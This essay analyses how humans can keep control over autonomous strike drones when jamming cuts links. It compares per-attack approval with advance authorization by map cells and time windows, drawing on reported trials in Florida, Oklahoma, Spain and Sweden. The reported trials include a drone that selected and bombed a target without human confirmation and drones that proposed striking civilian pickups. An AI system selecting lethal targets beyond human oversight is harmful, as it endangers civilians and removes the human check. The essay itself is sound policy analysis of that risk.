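Auterion's earlier trial in Florida used real explosives. The company reports that one operator commanded three strike drones, which destroyed three separate targets. In a demonstration in late 2025, more than one operator had guided a group of ten drones from different manufacturers, according to Auterion.

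Accounts of the Florida trial differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit" and that three follower drones then attack. Auterion told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the drone pointed out the tanks and the operator confirmed them, but someone who saw only the video would conclude that a machine had chosen the targets.

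The June trial in Florida was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon program for which officials selected 27 companies to develop groups of armed drones. The trial produced the clearest reported case of a human refusing a machine's proposal. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some proposed attacking civilians' white Chevrolet pickups outside the area set for the operation, and human commanders rejected the targets.

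A defense official told Manson that the software had probably fallen back on an old pattern, because its developers had trained it to recognize white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert. This is the timber-truck problem in a real test. In surroundings that differed from its training, the software made a mistake that a person could easily catch.

The pickups were outside the drones' operating area, which points to a second failure. A drone that knows its own position and the area's boundary should be able to reject a target outside it without human help. Either these drones lacked that check or it didn't work. A reliable check would have protected these pickups, but not a similar truck inside the boundary.

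The official described people in these trials as "on the loop" because the drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but added that a human commander confirms the choice of target. If the drones cannot attack until the commander confirms, the commander is in the loop by the usual definition. If the commander had only a veto, the drones would have attacked the pickups had the link failed.

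The trial shows that human approval can stop a serious error, but not how often it does. Manson's article doesn't report how many proposals there were, how long commanders had to consider each one, or whether they also approved any wrong targets.

In a Swedish trial in September 2026, a drone chose a target by itself and bombed it without final human approval, within limits that a person had drawn on a map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

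### Shield AI's relay

Shield AI, an American company, tested Hivemind, its software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, in Oklahoma. Hivemind coordinated a V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically, with several faster drones called Hornets from the European company Destinus. (The Hornets over Mariupol are a different drone.) The V-BAT served as a relay in a mesh network between the ground station and the Hornets, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* and MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026).

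The team loaded a mission plan before launch and sent new instructions during the flight, and the drones changed their paths and formation to match. The trial is relevant to human approval because an approval, like a new instruction, has to get from the ground to a distant drone at the right time.

Defence Blog writes that a relay at altitude can maintain the connection when an enemy blocks or jams the direct path. That is true in principle, but the article doesn't mention any jamming of the link in Oklahoma or any request to attack, and it doesn't report how many messages arrived or how late they were.

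The next phase, in Segovia, Spain, more closely resembled an attack. Shield AI (2026) reports that a Hornet followed the terrain, received updated target information in flight and carried out its final maneuver "on operator command". The Hornet, designed to intercept other drones, stood in for the Ruta, a jet-powered strike drone that Destinus also makes.

Deferral requires human permission for the final maneuver. The company did not describe what the operator saw before giving the command, or what the drone would have done without it. It planned to go to Ukraine next, with a V-BAT and several Rutas. Real jamming there could test whether the operator's command still gets through the relay.

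Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most American commercial firms can't get access to test ranges with the conditions their products might face in the field. They can't run jamming tests just anywhere, because strong jamming can disturb aircraft navigation and phone networks far beyond the test site. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, wanted to improve their access to realistic ranges.

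### Plain-language orders for a mixed fleet

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the 2026 program most like CODE in ambition. It is meant to let one operator direct a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organization for uncrewed weapons, launched it on January 13 with up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026).

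CODE's operator drew boxes on a map and clicked on menus. In the new program, operators would give orders by voice, text or touch, and the software would turn them into detailed instructions for each vehicle. The program's leaders want people to command machines the way they already command troops, by stating the desired effect, the limits and the timing.

Breaking Defense reports that the rules for companies require the software to work effectively "under intermittent connectivity", and that it may eventually have to run without access to distant computers. The software must also show operators realistically whether they can communicate with the vehicles and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

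That last requirement addresses a danger that would never appear in a trial with a perfect link. Suppose the map shows an aircraft circling harmlessly, but its last report is ten minutes old. The supervisor may think there is still time to cancel an approval, although the aircraft has already moved on and can't receive the cancellation. If the display marked the position as old and the link as dead, the supervisor could at least warn nearby troops or ask for another aircraft to check the area.

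On November 19 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program. It said the software would reduce operators' workload and give commanders more options, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL involved in the work said that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The announcement doesn't mention jamming or whether the operator approves each attack. The Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends.

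Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted operations at "increased speed and tempo". The two aims conflict if faster operations produce more requests than one person can judge.

Plain-language commands could add errors. One sample command in the rules tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A human soldier would probably ask what counts as a threat and what to do if one crosses. The software also has to get those answers from the operator while the link still works. Otherwise, it will have to determine without the operator whether "unless" was permission to fire.

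## Could people authorize attacks in advance, by place and time?

Under advance authorization, a commander decides before takeoff what the vehicles may attack, where, and during which hours. The vehicles don't need separate approval for each target, so they don't depend on a message that jamming could block. A person still decides to use force, but without seeing the particular target.

### Carey's map

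In a Lieber Institute essay, Carey dismisses hurried approvals and proposes a detailed replacement. It starts with what Carey calls a program, which specifies the target classes a machine may engage, the rules it applies, and how much it may do by itself. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air defense system already choose among such programs rather than approving every intercept.

Choosing a program works less well for drones. In one flight, an attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground. A program strict enough for the village gives up most of the benefit of autonomy when the drone is over the empty ground. Someone could switch programs during the flight, but only over a working link.

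Carey would therefore load the switches before launch and tie them to position and time. Testers first rate how reliably each system can carry out each program, such as attacking missile launchers without asking. The commander then divides the battlefield into cells, classifies each cell by risk, and sets a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited time. A drone may use a program in a cell only if its rating is high enough. For the launcher hunt, part of the map might look like this:

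| Cell | Risk | Ceiling for the six aircraft | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ridge | Low, with no civilians or friendly troops | May attack launchers without asking | 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Valley road with timber trucks | Medium | Must ask before each attack | 14:00 to 20:00 |
| Village with a hospital | High | Must ask, because their rating is too low | 14:00 to 20:00 |

When the time window closes or the aircraft crosses the boundary, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Carey doesn't define that mode. For these aircraft, it could be deferral, in which they keep searching but hold fire until the supervisor approves.

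Carey would let a machine with a high enough rating choose its own targets even in the hospital cell, and would require direct human control only for machines with lower ratings.

Every cell has an author, a time stamp and an expiry. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the system's rating was legitimate. A supervisor's "yes" is also recorded, but the record shows little about what the supervisor noticed in the picture.

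Carey presents the scheme as an extension of existing practice and cites kill boxes and minefields. A kill box is an area where aircraft may attack during set hours. It mainly frees pilots from coordinating each strike with ground forces. Pilots must still identify their targets, so it is a weak precedent for letting a machine identify them. A minefield is a closer precedent, because mines explode without anyone approving each attack. Minefields also show why expiry matters, since mines have killed civilians decades after wars ended.

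### Petraeus and Flanagan's case

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan write in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." The site QOSHE reposted the essay from Foreign Affairs.

They expect a shift to what they call "autonomy from launch". Groups of machines would coordinate with one another, adapt to events and choose among authorized actions when out of contact with people. Commanders would specify beforehand the permitted and prohibited actions, the area, the time limits, the targets, the conditions for aborting, and what a machine should do in unforeseen situations. People would monitor the mission and could redirect or abort it while communications lasted.

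Petraeus and Flanagan compare authorizing attacks in advance to the way commanders delegate to trusted subordinates, but say that software needs far more explicit limits. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, an account of a 2026 experiment with drone swarms, also compares it to giving orders to a soldier. But a soldier who is told to attack launchers on a ridge and finds a school outing there will usually understand that the order no longer applies. Software will stop only if somebody foresaw that case, or a more general one that covers it.

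The essay's main combat example doesn't support its claim about waiting. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions by hand. The attack succeeded with people in control of every machine. Petraeus and Flanagan report that the brigade lost no system to jamming, which they credit to careful planning and disciplined communications. The essay's stronger evidence is that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

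### What people decided in the Swedish trial

The Swedish trial that Amir reported in September 2026 took place in January, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. A small BAE Systems drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout flew over a test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

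People had defined the mission and its limits, including the area on the map, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never intervened. Nobody chose the engineering vehicle as the target or confirmed it before the strike. In US policy terms, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon, and the people had authorized the attack in advance.

The link worked throughout, so an operator could have approved the target. The trial shows that a small drone can find, rank and hit a target without being told which one. It doesn't show how the drone behaves when the link fails. No account describes a boundary that was hard for the drone to stay within, a time window that closed during the flight, or civilians who turned up. BAE's press release about the three-day event doesn't mention the strike.

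Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the software in more detail. It describes a winter demonstration at the same Swedish site but names a different drone, so it may concern another flight. The target types were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software scored each detected object using criteria set for the mission and passed the object with the highest score to the steering system. If a higher-scoring object came into view, the drone could switch to it without human approval. If it lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and searched again.

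A supervisor has to decide whether to attack anything at all. Ranking the objects in view doesn't settle that, because one always comes first, even when all of them are bad targets. The software therefore also needs a minimum standard that an object must meet before it is attacked, and a check for people nearby. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold for picking up a lost target again, but no check for civilians.

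### What has to stay true after takeoff

People who authorize an attack in advance rely on assumptions about the map, the aircraft's position and its recognition software instead of a live link. Any of these assumptions could be wrong without anyone noticing during the flight.

The map becomes less accurate from the moment the commander draws it. Suppose civilians enter a cell at random, once every 12 hours on average. If the intelligence behind the map is four hours old at launch and the aircraft attacks two hours later, the chance that somebody has entered since the intelligence was collected is 39 percent. For a supervisor looking at a picture six and a half minutes old, the chance is under 1 percent.

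Civilians can be in the cell without being in danger. If the cell covers 25 square kilometers and civilians are equally likely to be anywhere in it, only about one group in 800 would be within 100 meters of the launcher. The real share is higher, because families and launchers use the same roads. Civilians who arrive by truck run a greater risk, because the software could mistake their truck for the target. At the error rate from the earlier example, it would mistake one truck in 20 for a launcher.

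An aircraft's position is harder to know when the enemy jams GPS. The aircraft can track its own turns and accelerations (inertial navigation), but the error grows with time. Carey acknowledges this and says that a system whose uncertainty exceeds a cell's tolerance should not operate autonomously there. That rule can make much of a cell unusable. Suppose the possible error grows steadily and reaches one kilometer after an hour. The target must then be at least as far from any stricter neighboring cell as the possible error at that time. If a square cell five kilometers across has stricter neighbors on all sides, 64 percent of its area remains usable after half an hour, 36 percent after an hour and 4 percent after two. A cell one kilometer across has no usable area left after half an hour.

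Cameras can help drones estimate their position. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* describes drones that combine optical sensors with inertial navigation, but snow, fog and darkness hide the landmarks the sensors need. Scaleout reports locating targets to within one or two meters, but its drone probably had satellite navigation, since Scaleout lists GPS drift as a source of error. A 500-meter error in an aircraft's own position will cause an error of about the same size in its estimate of the target's position.

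The recognition software has to work in the cell where the aircraft uses it. Scaleout says that heavy fog challenged its detection models and that camouflage, arctic conditions or new kinds of target will degrade them. Certification is supposed to catch such weaknesses, but it takes a lot of testing. If a system meets 300 civilian trucks and mistakes none of them for a launcher, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trucks without a mistake, and they have to test separately in snow, forest and desert.

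A rating also applies only to the software version testers examined. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. Either testers repeat much of the work for every update, or commanders use drones with unrated software.

A good map makes mediocre software safer, because a commander can use it to choose places where there is little to confuse with a launcher. In the earlier example, only 15 percent of the software's alerts were correct in a busy valley, but 95 percent would be correct on a ridge with one launcher and one other truck. This is the best technical argument for Carey's cells, but it depends on the map staying accurate. If nine more trucks drive onto the ridge, the share of correct alerts falls to 64 percent, even though the aircraft's rating doesn't change.

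### The launcher hunt under both schemes

| Situation | Deferral | Advance authorization by cell |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated launcher on the ridge, link jammed | Aircraft hold fire and the launcher probably escapes | Aircraft attack at once |
| Launcher has moved beside the village | Supervisor decides, if the messages get through | Aircraft must ask, if the map and their position are right |
| Civilians reach the ridge after launch | Supervisor may see them, and a dead link prevents the attack | Aircraft attack unless their own software detects the civilians |

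The isolated launcher is the strongest case for advance authorization. Under jamming as heavy as in the earlier example, only a quarter of approvals arrive in time, but aircraft authorized before takeoff could attack almost every launcher their software recognizes. If the ridge really is otherwise empty, a supervisor could add little beyond checking that the object isn't a decoy or a lost timber truck.

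If the launcher moves beside the village, and a good map marks that spot as outside the authorized area, the aircraft have to ask a person before attacking under either scheme. A boundary can be more dependable than a tired supervisor whose close-up is 40 meters wide and doesn't show the houses. But the aircraft have to check the boundary reliably. In the Pentagon's June trial, drones proposed attacking white pickups outside their area, and people stopped the attacks.

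A moving target could leave the authorized area before the weapon arrives. At 60 kilometers per hour, the launcher covers a kilometer in a minute. If the weapon takes a minute to arrive, an attack that starts legitimately on the ridge could end among the houses. The aircraft would have to hold fire well before the launcher reached the boundary, or use a weapon that can break off the attack by itself.

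Civilians on the ridge are the hardest case for Carey. Suppose a family leaves the village on a tractor and stops near the launcher. The commander may hear of it by phone and want to close the cell, but jamming keeps the order from reaching the aircraft. Deferral would prevent an attack while the link is down, but advance authorization leaves the family at risk until the window ends.

The machine's one advantage here is that its software can examine its camera's full video, which never has to cross the link, while the supervisor gets a single 20-kilobyte picture. Good software for detecting people might find the family when the supervisor could not. Engineers could also have it treat any possible person as a reason to hold fire and ask the supervisor.

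### The case for judging each attack

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that broken communications are the strongest military reason for autonomy. It argues that autonomy is also most dangerous when communications fail, because people can't recall the weapon. It concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy rest on the same facts.

A technical objection weakens Carey's comparison with Aegis. Engineers wrote Aegis's rules as explicit instructions and can trace why it acted as it did. An image classifier learns its rules from examples, so its mistakes in unfamiliar terrain are hard to predict. A commander who authorizes attacks by a classifier therefore has to rely much more on tests done elsewhere than a captain who selects an Aegis program, who knows fairly well what it will do.

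Carey can reply that certification exists to deal with this. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a published record of training data and known failures. It would allow fully autonomous attacks as an exception for particular missions. The two sides disagree mostly about the default. Carey would make the map the main safeguard, while the group would require a human decision on each attack unless a commander had a reason to waive it.

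Authorizing attacks in advance also raises a legal and moral objection that better software doesn't remove. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, so somebody has to be in a position to notice. Carey answers that the law's central judgments are largely about the environment, such as where civilians are and what a strike in that place would risk. That is true of many bombing raids, but proportionality also depends on the particular target's military value. A launcher about to fire at a city may justify a risk that an empty one under repair does not, and a commander classifying the ridge at noon can't know which of them the aircraft will find at three.

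Several forces still require, or say they require, a person to be involved in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, though one Ukrainian drone maker wants them changed. Sweden is buying strike drones from the Danish company Nordic Wing, which says in Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true* that a person always confirms the target. If the drone loses its radio link for a prolonged period, it destroys itself in the air.

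Limits on a map also restrain only commanders who draw them in good faith. A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The drone was heading for a gas station and hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck and believe they can prove that AI selects the final target on such drones. If the operators had drawn a cell around that part of the city and marked it low-risk, the attack could have followed Carey's procedure and killed the same people.

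### Mixed rules, and who draws the boundary

A force can use both schemes on the same flight. Petraeus and Flanagan give an example in which machines may attack enemy armored vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but need human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. That requirement is stricter than Carey's rule, because even the highest rating doesn't remove it. If the aircraft's navigation may be off by 500 meters, it needs confirmation within a kilometer of the hospital, which quadruples the protected area.

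Another combination would authorize attacks on fixed military objects in advance and defer all others until a person approves them. The advance authorization would add little, because a person can approve an attack on a known radar before takeoff, and fixed objects found later will usually still be there when an approval arrives.

The combination mainly saves the supervisor time. If half of the requests from six aircraft concern such objects, removing those requests cuts the average wait for the rest from 75 seconds to about 43. But the launcher still falls under deferral, and jamming still protects it. The combination is safe largely because it excludes the targets that commanders most want to attack without waiting.

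To catch launchers under jamming, the commander has to authorize attacks on something that moves and can look like a truck. Such authorization is easiest to defend when the target has a signature that civilian objects rarely share. InternetUA points out that the Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. It homes in on their transmissions, which a timber truck doesn't produce. A missile launcher often produces no such signal, so the authorization has to depend more on the place. The ridge would need to be empty, the window short, and the aircraft would have to request approval whenever it detected a possible person or an unexpected vehicle.

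If people authorize attacks in advance by place and time, an enemy can't change what the aircraft may do by jamming the link, as it could if the aircraft gained authority whenever the link failed. The enemy can still put decoys in the authorized area, or work out from past strikes where the aircraft attack without asking and keep its launchers elsewhere, such as beside a village.

Carey proposes that commanders draw the boundaries from intelligence their staffs already produce. But a commander who has lost soldiers to the launcher has a reason to call a valley low-risk when the evidence is unclear. One remedy is for national authorities to set the minimum distance from hospitals and the target classes that always require approval, and for testers outside the unit to issue the ratings. The commander could then tighten those limits but not loosen them.

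Somebody also has to keep the map current. Carey says that, unlike approvals, cells can be sized so that a person has time to think about each one. An area 50 kilometers square contains 100 cells if each is five kilometers across, and one officer spending 30 seconds on each could review them all in 50 minutes. But a cell that size may hold both the ridge and the village, and the commander would have to apply the village's limits to all of it. Cells one kilometer across would separate the two, but there would be 2,500 of them, and a full review would take almost 21 hours. Officers could check only the cells where something had changed, but they would have to know about the change. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps if a human made the final decision, though an officer who approved all 2,500 cells in an hour would have less than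 a second and a half for each.
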